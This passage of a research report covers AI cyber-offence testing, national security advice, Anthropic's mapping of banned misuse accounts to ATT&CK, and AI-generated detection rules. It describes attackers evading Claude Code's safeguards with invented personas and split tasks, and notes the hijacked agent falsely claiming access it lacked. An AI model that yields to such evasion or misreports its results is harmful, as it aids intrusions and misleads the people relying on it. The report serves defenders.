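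These bodies described the same test very differently. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before. Ofcom called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. ASD wrote that it was the first to chain individual tasks into a complete intrusion, though it was not dramatically better at the tasks themselves.

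All three descriptions could be fair, as a simple calculation shows. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of succeeding at each step would complete 30% of its attacks, and a model with a 98.4% chance would complete 60%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. The real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

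In December a harder test led to new advice. AISI reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest of the further ranges it had built in consultation with NCSC. This network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. Its designers had also put it through threat modelling and a security review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

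The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

| Finding | Inference | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network (AISI) | Models can exploit weak security, and more models like this will follow | Install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs |
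| AI capabilities double every four months, not every eight (Kendall and Jarvis) | Businesses should plan for rapid change over the next year | Discuss cyber risk at board level, get Cyber Essentials and join Early Warning |
| The model struggled in more complex networks (ASD) | Existing controls still slow AI-enabled attackers | Build layered defences that restrict movement between machines |
| Cheap downloadable models can reproduce many of Mythos Preview's methods of finding flaws (ASD) | Attackers may no longer lag many months behind the best models | Patch promptly and reduce exposure |
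| Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, according to Anthropic (New Zealand's NCSC) | More flaws will come to light | Check whether patching can speed up, and divide networks |
| Two models broke into a hardened network in every completed run (AISI) | Existing risk assessments need another look (NCSC) | Reassess risks, reduce internet exposure and patch within hours |

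The inference about complex networks is the weakest in the table. The older version failed on the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI had warned that this failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version then completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts. A range without working defences is poor evidence that layered defences slow AI-enabled attackers, though they may well do so.

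### Would the advice have differed without the test?

ASD's two documents allow a rough comparison of its advice before and after AISI's test. The 9 April version already contained the most demanding instructions, which were to patch every day and to consider applying every patch regardless of its severity rating. ASD's reasons were that attackers can chain minor flaws together and that severity ratings may not keep pace with new discoveries, and neither depended on AISI's test. In the update, ASD wrote that later developments had confirmed its original advice. The clearest addition was advice to maintain and rehearse incident response plans. This advice suits a test in which the intruder starts inside the network, but ASD did not make the connection, and such plans were standard advice long before AI agents.

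New Zealand's document supports the same conclusion. It cites Anthropic's report but not AISI's test, and it recommends much the same measures as Britain and Australia do.

Britain's requests to obtain Cyber Essentials and join Early Warning would almost certainly have been the same without AISI's test. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the steps against AI-driven threats were "the same cyber hygiene measures" as for traditional ones. The test had more influence on the request to raise cyber risk at the next board meeting, since AISI's findings were the ministers' main argument for acting now. AISI's recommendation to keep comprehensive logs is sensible, but its test provides no evidence for it, because nobody in the simulated company was reading any logs.

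The December advice depends more on its test. NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. A hospital can act on that by checking the date of its analysis. Without a result like the one from Zero Energy, NCSC would have had much less reason to tell organisations with well-built networks to redo their risk analyses.

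### Ordinary good practice, or a reason to hurry?

Critics can fairly object that advice does not result from a test if it would be the same whatever the test found. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts, ministers would almost certainly not have told businesses to give up Cyber Essentials. Even in December, fromIT's security specialist saw nothing new in NCSC's advice except how quickly it had to be followed. The hospital already knew it should divide its network, but it had not done so because the work costs money and interrupts care. A general list of good practices does not help it choose what to do first.

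The Frontier Model Forum also disputes that there was a sudden jump. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025, largely correctly, that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. If progress was predictable, organisations should have been preparing already. But AISI's cyber measurements show Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well above the earlier trend, and a good forecast of general programming ability does not rule out a jump in hacking ability.

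AISI recorded how far each model got through The Last Ones, a cyber range, but the national advice did not use this more specific evidence. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If AISI knew why, NCSC could tell defenders which obstacle had stopped a model that anyone can download. But AISI warns that a model may stall either because the step is too hard or because the model cannot sustain a long plan. Rerunning the range from step 12 would help show which was the cause.

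The reply to the critics is that old advice can become more urgent. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, responded to the open letter by arguing that the speed and scale of finding flaws had changed, and that business leaders could no longer treat the risk as abstract.

Suppose intrusions cost the hospital an expected $400,000 a year and dividing the network would halve that. Waiting a year would save $300,000 because some of the old equipment is due for replacement then. If the threat stays constant, waiting adds only $200,000 of expected damage, so the hospital should wait. If AI doubles the expected damage from intrusions, waiting adds $400,000 and the hospital should start now. The hospital should divide its network in both cases, but it needs to budget for the work this year only in the second.

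For this decision the hospital needs to know how much its own risk has risen, and it cannot learn that from three successes in an undefended range. The April result gave boards a reason to review their plans but little help in reordering the work. The December result is more useful here, since it weakens the case for postponing work on a network simply because it is well built.

Government priorities may also have shifted. A week after the open letter, Jarvis called on AI companies to help build automated defences for critical networks, according to the UK government. But he was speaking at a major annual security conference, so the plan may predate the test.

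### How long the advice stays valid

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, replacing a November 2025 estimate of eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete 16-minute tasks. From that starting point, a year of progress would bring models to 45-minute tasks at the slower rate and 94-minute tasks at the faster one.

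Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, which would mean 128 minutes after a year. Their wording is broader than the measurement, which covers self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Four months is also slightly faster than AISI's estimate, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. The four-month figure may still prove more accurate, since the newest models exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

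AISI's tasks are now too easy to settle the question. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Runs on the ranges could use 100 million. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length.

For many defenders, a more useful number is the time until anyone can download a comparable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this delay as preparation time. In its tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched leading closed models from four months earlier on individual tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the ranges. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.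 The two organisations use different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened.

If the lag is four to seven months, downloadable models should match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. With Epoch AI's figure, the range is October or November. AISI cautions that its measurement may not predict how quickly downloadable models will reproduce Mythos Preview's jump. Adding Epoch AI's lag to the date of the Zero Energy result suggests that downloadable models will match that result in June or July 2027, with the same caveat.

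The lag affects which work should come first. If the hospital had started a year-long project to divide its network when the open letter arrived, it would finish in April 2027, about five months after its preparation time ends. In the meantime, it would need quicker measures, such as disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet. The price of running the models is unlikely to give the hospital much extra time. AISI estimated that a full-length run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

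The advice to install updates will stay valid for as long as software has flaws, but the assumptions behind the April advice soon became outdated. AISI's finding that models could attack weakly defended networks had to be extended to hardened ones in less than eight months. ASD's reassurance about complex networks lost much of its support when the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the industrial range.

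Agencies could publish the assumption behind each recommendation and the test result that would change it. In April, for example, NCSC could have told well-defended organisations that they could keep to their normal schedule until a model broke into a hardened range. Those organisations would then have known on 1 December that the schedule no longer applied.

### The American route

In the United States, much less of the evidence is public. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted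 partners. They can also work with officials to choose partners that get early access in order to protect critical infrastructure.

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The standards for the tests remained classified, and the White House did not announce any agreements with developers or the methods it would use, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

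Under the order, officials share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hospitals and other defenders are not named as recipients, although they may benefit indirectly. The order instructs CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, to issue directives to federal agencies and to help organisations such as rural hospitals obtain security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to find software flaws and coordinate patches. Defenders could therefore follow a directive or install a patch that was influenced by a test result they never saw.

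NIST's testing centre, now called CAISSI, used to share its results more openly. In July it published the comparison of Kimi K3 with American models. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, and in November it was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

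CAISSI still publishes on methods. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI). But no public American advice appears to cite a result from the classified tests.

Secrecy lets officials test models against realistic targets without showing attackers which methods work, and a hospital does not need to know a model's score to install a patch. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the evidence supports the advice. AISI had published that the British range lacked defenders, so ASD could tell its readers about that limitation. If CISA orders faster patching after a classified test, a hospital cannot find out whether the test network resembled its own. An American hospital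 that wants figures to show its board has to get them from AISI, AI companies or private testers.

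## Mapping observed misuse for threat intelligence

AI companies have records of what attackers have asked their models to do, which no capability test produces. When a company bans an account for hacking, its investigators can study the logs and prepare threat intelligence for defenders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company does this. Staff detect suspicious activity through automated tools, tips and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user did and, where the evidence allows, who is responsible. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve Anthropic's safeguards, and share them with governments, other investigators or the public.

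### From banned accounts to techniques

Individual cases are hard to compare, so Anthropic's researchers used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched each technique to an ATT&CK identifier.

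Suppose a user uses the model to disguise a malicious program, list the accounts on a company's network and copy stored passwords. The entry would list T1027 (Obfuscated Files or Information), T1087 (Account Discovery) and T1003 (OS Credential Dumping). A computer can compare that entry with thousands of others, but the entry doesn't show how quickly the steps followed each other, whether they worked, or whether the user or the model ran the commands.

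The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, across all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics. The median account used the model for 16 techniques.

| What the model helped with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30% |
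| Lateral movement (going from one machine to others in the network) | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement, and the four late-stage tactics made up less than 9% of all observations. The second row is probably the most useful for a hospital, because if two-thirds of these users had a model disguise their code, antivirus software that recognises only known files will miss more of that code.

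### Adding or multiplying

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which Anthropic describes as having three parts. "Threat" (up to 35 points) covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" (up to 35) covers how far the model can enable the harm and which interface the user chose, with coding tools and direct programming access scoring highest. "Impact" (up to 30) covers actual or potential consequences. Claude, Anthropic's own model, grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and the use of tools.

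Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them does no harm. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they wanted to find the accounts that deserve attention, including those where one part is missing or unclear. Four invented accounts show the difference. The last column shows the product of the three parts, each taken as a fraction of its maximum, times 100.

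| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist inside a company's network | 28 | 28 | 24 | 80 | 51 |
| Malware writer with no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Hobbyist who builds a working worm by accident | 0 | 28 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
| Small-time fraudster with a few victims | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6 |

Multiplying the three parts of the score gives the malware writer a zero until somebody is hurt, which is too late for an investigator who hopes to prevent it. Adding them keeps him near the top, but it also puts the harmless hobbyist above a fraudster who is already robbing people, and it scores the extortionist only twice as high as the fraudster instead of eight times as high. Guru and colleagues accept that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a hospital cannot use them in a calculation of expected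 damage like SaferAI's, where there is good reason to multiply. If a company published the three parts next to the total, readers could combine them to suit their own purpose.

The score also makes some of the findings hard to interpret. Accounts that used the model for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. But Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight, so the scoring itself may have created part of that link. They did check whether technical skill had the same problem. When they removed skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28, or about 8% of the variation). This is better evidence that unskilled users can now do dangerous things with a model.

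### The GTG-1002 campaign

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a spying operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, according to MITRE, and got into several of them.

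The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source security testing tools. They broke the attack into small tasks and used invented personas to get around the model's safeguards. The agent then mapped a target's systems, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud network. It decided for itself what to probe next. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while the AI did 80–90% of the work, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025). A person also directed the final download of stolen data.

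Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that the agent regularly claimed access it did not have, or presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed the campaign.

Guru and colleagues mapped the campaign to 30 techniques in 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts had more than 30 techniques. An analyst who ranked accounts by number of techniques would have overlooked the most dangerous one.

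A count of techniques measures how many kinds of action an attack involves, but not whether a person or an AI agent links them together. Two attackers might each use a model to scan a network, steal a password and copy a database. One asks for a script, runs it, returns the next day with an error message and takes a week to reach the data. The other has an agent that does all of it in an hour, at 30 companies simultaneously. Both attackers would have a technique count of three. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (*r* = 0.27), and the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

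The sequence was hard for Anthropic to see too. Irregular argues that each request looked like normal security work and that only the order of the requests over time revealed the campaign. A more careful group could split its requests among several AI companies so that none receives enough of the sequence to recognise it.

Even the list of techniques depends on who compiles it. MITRE's entry for the campaign contains 26 techniques and sub-techniques, but omits three that Anthropic lists, including the use of remote-login services and the exploitation of flaws in them. MITRE mentions lateral movement in its summary of the campaign but lists no technique under that tactic. It files the use of stolen credentials on internal systems under Valid Accounts instead. Either choice is defensible, but a hospital that chose its defences from MITRE's list would not be prompted to watch for lateral movement,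 which Guru and colleagues consider the best marker of a high-risk attacker.

### Behaviour without an identifier

When Guru and colleagues did their mapping, ATT&CK already had an identifier for obtaining access to AI tools (T1588.007), but none for an AI agent that runs a whole attack chain, picks its own targets, changes course in response to what it finds, or acts without human approval. The fact that all 13,873 observations fitted existing categories doesn't show that ATT&CK covers such agents, because an analyst who breaks an agent's work into separate techniques will always find a category for each piece.

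Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics and describe how an attacker links techniques together. In June 2026 Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, added AI-related techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists two of the new techniques as direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds hostile instructions to an AI system, either openly or hidden in material the system reads. Both matter to a hospital that has its own AI assistant, but they are attacks on AI tools, whereas GTG-1002 used an AI tool to attack its victims.

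Version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK came out in April, after Guru and colleagues collected their data. It added an identifier for using public AI services to research a target. It also split the tactic Defense Evasion in two, with one tactic for hiding and another for disabling security tools. The study found Defense Evasion in 84% of accounts, but that figure no longer matches a single tactic, so a security team has to map those accounts again before comparing them with newer cases.

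There is a reasonable case against hurrying to add an identifier for AI orchestration. Defenders use ATT&CK largely to decide what to look for, and a hospital, for example, cannot see who or what is choosing an intruder's next step. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) says that most of attackers' use of public AI happens out of the target's sight, and suggests looking for related stages such as the break-in. An orchestration identifier would probably help AI companies and investigators exchange cases more than it would help the hospital write an alert. The hospital can still look for the consequences of orchestration, such as one account making far more login attempts in a minute than a person could.

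### Tests and misuse side by side

Preparing malicious code was the most expensive stage in Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs, and most of Anthropic's banned users wanted help with it. This match supports the idea that attackers use AI for the expensive parts of an attack. But it does not measure uplift, because a competent programmer who saves an hour and a novice who could never have written the program each count as one account.

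Tests and observed misuse differ most on lateral movement. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's entire simulated company network in April 2026, yet only 6.5% of the banned accounts used a model to move between machines. The banned users generally had weaker models with safeguards switched on. Some may have used other software for this step, and many never needed to move between machines at all. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that models can't help with lateral movement, and a hospital should not postpone dividing its network because of it.

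The espionage group GTG-1002 was running multi-stage intrusions against real organisations about seven months before any model completed AISI's range. The range required a model to finish alone, whereas the group's operators could correct theirs when it went wrong. Defenders who wait for a model to pass a fully autonomous test may therefore prepare too late for attackers who are willing to correct its mistakes.

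Later cases suggest that GTG-1002's methods have spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports the same approach in every class of attacker the company's team investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and notes that anyone can download software that reproduces much of this approach. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

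Those cases don't contradict the 6.5% figure, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and warns that they are not typical. The June study is the better guide to what misusers commonly do, while the September report is more useful for judging how fast the worst of them can work.

Google can observe attacks from the victim's side because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates breaches. In *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026), Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence staff advise organisations on intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks, which are agent programs built for legitimate security testing. Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, reports that spies increasingly use them. Breach investigators can find such attacks whichever company's model the attacker used, including a downloaded model that no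 company monitors. However, they may never learn what the attacker typed, which an AI company's logs contain. OpenAI also publishes reports on accounts it has banned, but each company selects cases by its own rules, so nobody can add their numbers to estimate the total.

### How far to trust the numbers

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. If the accounts divide about evenly between the two halves, the rise is too large to be due to chance. Changes in what Anthropic detected might explain it.

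The ratio of higher-risk to lower-risk accounts in the study rose from 0.50 to 1.28. If attackers had not changed at all, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding higher-risk accounts, relative to the others, to produce that rise. That would be a big improvement for six months, so better detection probably explains only part of the rise. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that detection may have contributed. They also found modest shifts in techniques, with account discovery up 8.9% and phishing down 8.6%, which are consistent with a real move by attackers towards working inside victims' networks.

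Reporting the share of attackers above a cut-off can also exaggerate a modest change. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points out of 100 would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. A hospital board would be much more alarmed to read that "most attackers are now medium risk or worse" than that "the typical score rose by six points", though both would be true under that assumption.

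The sample has other limits:

- It includes only Claude users. Attackers who prefer another company's model, or one they run themselves, may behave differently.
- It includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. The most careful attackers are the likeliest to be missing.
- Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to map. That probably favours long sessions with coding agents, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code.
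- An account is not a person. A gang can hold several, and ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from one of their victims.

Next year's figures may be even harder to compare, because Anthropic has used the study to retune its detection towards the behaviour of high-scoring accounts. It should now catch more of these accounts even if their total number stays the same.

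### Routes to defenders

Anthropic contributed 11 months of its data to Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study that many security teams use to set priorities. Verizon's own figures are based on a large set of actual breaches, which the misuse data lack. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites the Verizon report's finding that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and that this route had overtaken stolen credentials. The hospital can use this finding to argue for faster patching. The law firm sees the increase as support for Anthropic's findings, but the percentages alone cannot show whether AI caused it.

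Annual reports are slow, and some of the activity in Anthropic's study was more than a year old by the time the public could read about it. Government alerts can come out faster. CISA and foreign partners published their own guide to defending against such frameworks on 1 December, a month after Google's guidance on ARTEX. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, all describing familiar attacks that are now faster and reach further. CISA said that many of its longstanding recommendations remained critical (Geller, 2026, *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*). Observed misuse has led to much the same advice as AISI's tests did.

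Organisations share more sensitive details privately. Many industries have an information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where members warn each other about attacks even if they are competitors. American hospitals, for example, can join Health-ISAC. AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum have a separate agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This could help against an attacker who spreads work across several companies' models. Hospitals aren't party to the agreement, so they benefit only if a developer blocks the attacker or passes the warning on.

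The sender of a warning can limit its spread with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts it to the individuals who receive it. Amber allows them to tell colleagues and clients who need to know, green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows publication. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), a security company's report on threats to businesses that use language models, is labeled clear. It also carries a label from a second scheme, which governs what recipients may do with the information, such as whether they may probe an attacker's server and risk being noticed.

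Labels protect investigations and victims, but they can also keep a warning from reaching the person who needs it. If the hospital's representative hears about a malicious address in a red-labelled briefing, she cannot give it to the colleague who runs the firewall unless the source agrees. A laboratory can avoid this by splitting its report, labelling the victim's identity red and the address and technique green.

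### What a usable report contains

Suppose an AI company has banned an attacker who broke into a clinic. A useful report for a hospital facing similar attacks would explain that the intruder logged in with a pharmacist's stolen password (T1078), listed the clinic's other accounts within two minutes (T1087), and tried the same password on 40 machines in the next five (T1021). It would also include the version of ATT&CK used for these identifiers and the logs in which each step appeared. The timings matter as much as the identifiers, because the hospital needs to know how quickly its staff would have to react. A summary such as "A sophisticated actor used AI across the attack chain" would be accurate but wouldn't help the hospital.

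The report should also separate what the AI did from what the person did, and what the investigators saw from what they inferred. A model may have claimed a success that never happened, as GTG-1002's model did. If the company knows which control stopped or slowed the attack, it should include that, because it may be the most valuable information in the report.

Addresses and file fingerprints belong in it too, with the date they were last seen in use. The date matters because attackers can change their malware, as one suspected Russian group did by having AI agents rebuild it whenever a security product detected it. Finally, readers need to know how the company chose the case. The hospital has a reason to change its plans this month if the case was one of three break-ins the company investigated, but if it was the strangest of 800, it may only be worth a note for the next review.

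The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, published by a research centre run by MITRE, describe a study of 144 detection rules in which ATT&CK labels alone did not show how well the rules worked. For example, the hospital may already have a rule labelled T1078 that covers its office laptops but not the pharmacy.

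## Writing detection rules from simulated and real attacks

Suppose the hospital compares its rules with the report on the clinic and finds that none would catch the intruder's second step, which was to list the other accounts on the network. An analyst then has to write a new rule for that step.

She starts with recorded activity. The clinic's logs show that the pharmacist's account ran a built-in Windows command that lists users. From this she forms a hypothesis: a pharmacist has no reason to list every account on the network, but an intruder who has just arrived usually does. She then turns the hypothesis into a pattern that a computer can match. Many security teams write such patterns in Sigma, an open text format that software can translate for monitoring products such as Splunk, Elastic and Microsoft Sentinel. Her rule might look like this:

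```yaml
title: User listed accounts on the hospital network
status: experimental
tags:
  - attack.t1087.002
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '\net.exe'
    CommandLine|contains|all:
      - ' user'
      - '/domain'
  filter_support:
    User|contains: 'it-support'
  condition: selection and not filter_support
falsepositives:
  - Staff looking up a single account
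level: medium
```

| Field | What it does |
|---|---|
| title, status | Name the rule and warn colleagues that it is new |
| tags | Gives the ATT&CK identifier, here for listing the accounts on a network |
| logsource | Says which logs to search, here the Windows records of programs starting |
| detection: selection | Describes the activity to match: the program net.exe, started with both "user" and "/domain" in the command |
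| detection: filter_support | Describes activity to ignore, here anything an IT support account does |
| detection: condition | Combines the two: raise an alert if the selection matches and the filter does not |
| falsepositives | Lists known harmless causes for whoever reads the alert |
| level | Says how urgent an alert is |

The analyst adds the filter last, after running the rule without it on a month of ordinary logs. Suppose the rule matches 400 times, and 380 of the matches come from IT support staff, who use the same command to look up one account at a time. Filtering out support staff leaves 20 alerts a month, which her team can check. However, an intruder who takes over a support account can then list other accounts without triggering the rule.

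Finally, she runs the command herself on a pharmacy computer. If no alert appears, the rule doesn't work there, probably because the pharmacy's computers don't send the right logs.

### Staging attacks to get the logs

This method needs a recorded attack, and for a newly published software flaw there may be none. Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, has AI agents stage one. The system, built at the software company Dynatrace, uses five agents in a fixed order:

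1. The first collects public information about a known flaw, such as security advisories and the patch.
2. The second builds a small web application around the real vulnerable software package.
3. The third ranks possible ways to attack the application.
4. The fourth carries out the attack in an isolated environment. After each action, a separate AI model grades how far the attack has got, from 0 (no evidence of success) to 3 (full compromise). It goes by what the application did and ignores the agent's own account.
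5. If the attack reaches level 1, meaning that it has triggered the flaw, the fifth agent reads the trace, a record of every web request, command and file access. From this it writes Sigma rules and rules for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic.

Shaikh tried the system on 603 known flaws. The agents built a working application for 424 of them and triggered the flaw in 409. The average cost was $1.50 per flaw attempted, or about $2.20 per flaw triggered. Building the application was the main obstacle. The agents failed to do so for 74% of the flaws in Rust software but only 6% of those in PHP software.

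The agents triggered about 68% of the flaws, and their success rate varied little with the flaws' official severity scores or predicted likelihood of attack. The scores can still help a hospital decide what to patch, because Shaikh's applications were deliberately easy to exploit, while the predictions are about what attackers will actually do.

Shaikh also checked whether the web addresses, commands and file paths in each rule appeared word for word in the trace, which would show that the AI had not invented them. Divided by the number of recorded events, the scores were 0.307 for rules from attacks that reached level 2 or 3 and 0.175 for rules from level 1 attacks. But the scores did not differ significantly before this division, and the level 1 attacks had 2.4 times as many events, which lowered their result. This is therefore weak evidence that a deeper attack produces a better rule.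 A high score can even mean that a rule fits the test too closely. For example, a rule that looks for a web address found only in the test application would score perfectly but never match anything at a hospital.

Shaikh tested 392 Snort rules for false alarms by running them against 1,000 synthetic harmless web requests, and 93.4% of the rules raised none. Most of the others covered flaws where an attack looks just like a user submitting an ordinary form. A rule that passes this test could still raise many false alarms in use. For example, a rule that misfires on 0.3% of harmless requests has about a 5% chance of passing, but it would raise 3,000 false alarms on a system that handles a million such requests a day.

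Shaikh did not measure how many real attacks the rules catch. That would require replaying attacks through a working monitoring system.

FORGE also produces working attacks, and Shaikh has released its code. The test applications lack the logins and firewalls of real systems, so attackers would have to adapt the attacks and defenders would have to adapt the rules.

### Writing rules from reports

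Other systems start from written accounts of attacks. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, which splits a report into single attack steps and fills in missing details from ATT&CK and a public catalogue of software flaws. For each step, it searches more than 3,600 published rules for a similar one. One AI model adapts that rule and a second criticises the result, for up to five rounds.

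The team tested AutoSigma on 20 blog posts about cloud security that came with human-written rules. With a commercial model, every rule it wrote was valid, meaning software could translate it into a query. AutoSigma fully covered 83% of the human-written rules, compared with 74% for an earlier system, LLMCloudHunter. With a smaller model running on the team's own computer, 78% of the rules were valid and full coverage fell to 75%. A hospital that won't send its incident reports to an outside company would have to use a local model and accept results like these.

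None of the seven measures in that comparison counts false alarms. AutoSigma wrote an average of 21 rules per post, compared with LLMCloudHunter's 8, and each extra rule can raise more false alarms. On five reports about the hacking group APT41, AutoSigma's rules included about 95% of the addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces, compared with 18% for ChatGPT alone. That advantage may not last, since attackers can quickly replace most of those traces.

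*Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) instead trained a small model on published rules so that it can draft new ones without an internet connection. On 188 test cases, the trained model scored 8.17 out of 10, against 7.88 for the best general-purpose model and 4.61 for the same small model before training. An AI judge, gpt-oss:20b, gave these scores without running the rules on any logs. It was also the general-purpose model that scored 7.88, so any preference for its own rules would have narrowed the trained model's lead.

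The prompts also contained much of the answer, including the right log source, the field names and some of the values to match. The test therefore measures how well a model completes a rule that an analyst has already partly designed.

In one test case, gpt-oss:20b had to write a rule to catch people using curl, a common download program, to read files on their own computer. Its rule left out the program's name, so it would also have fired on any other program that opened files in the same way. The rule got full marks for syntax but 4 out of 10 for selectivity. Davaslioglu and Kompella want an analyst to test every draft on past logs and adjust it before use, as the hospital's analyst did with her own rule.

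*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real working conditions. The Microsoft team staged attacks on Linux computers and cloud systems and kept one to three days of logs, which also contained harmless activity. In each of 50 tasks, an AI agent had to find the relevant threat report, explore the logs, and write a Sigma rule and a working query. The quality of the rule and query counted for 65% of the score, and the steps along the way counted for the rest.

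Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, at 0.637 out of 1. It earned 76% of the points for the intermediate steps but only 57% of those for the rule and query. Across all models, the average was 0.585 on Linux tasks and 0.282 on cloud tasks, where an analyst has to connect events from several logs. The results date from March 2026, so newer models may do considerably better.

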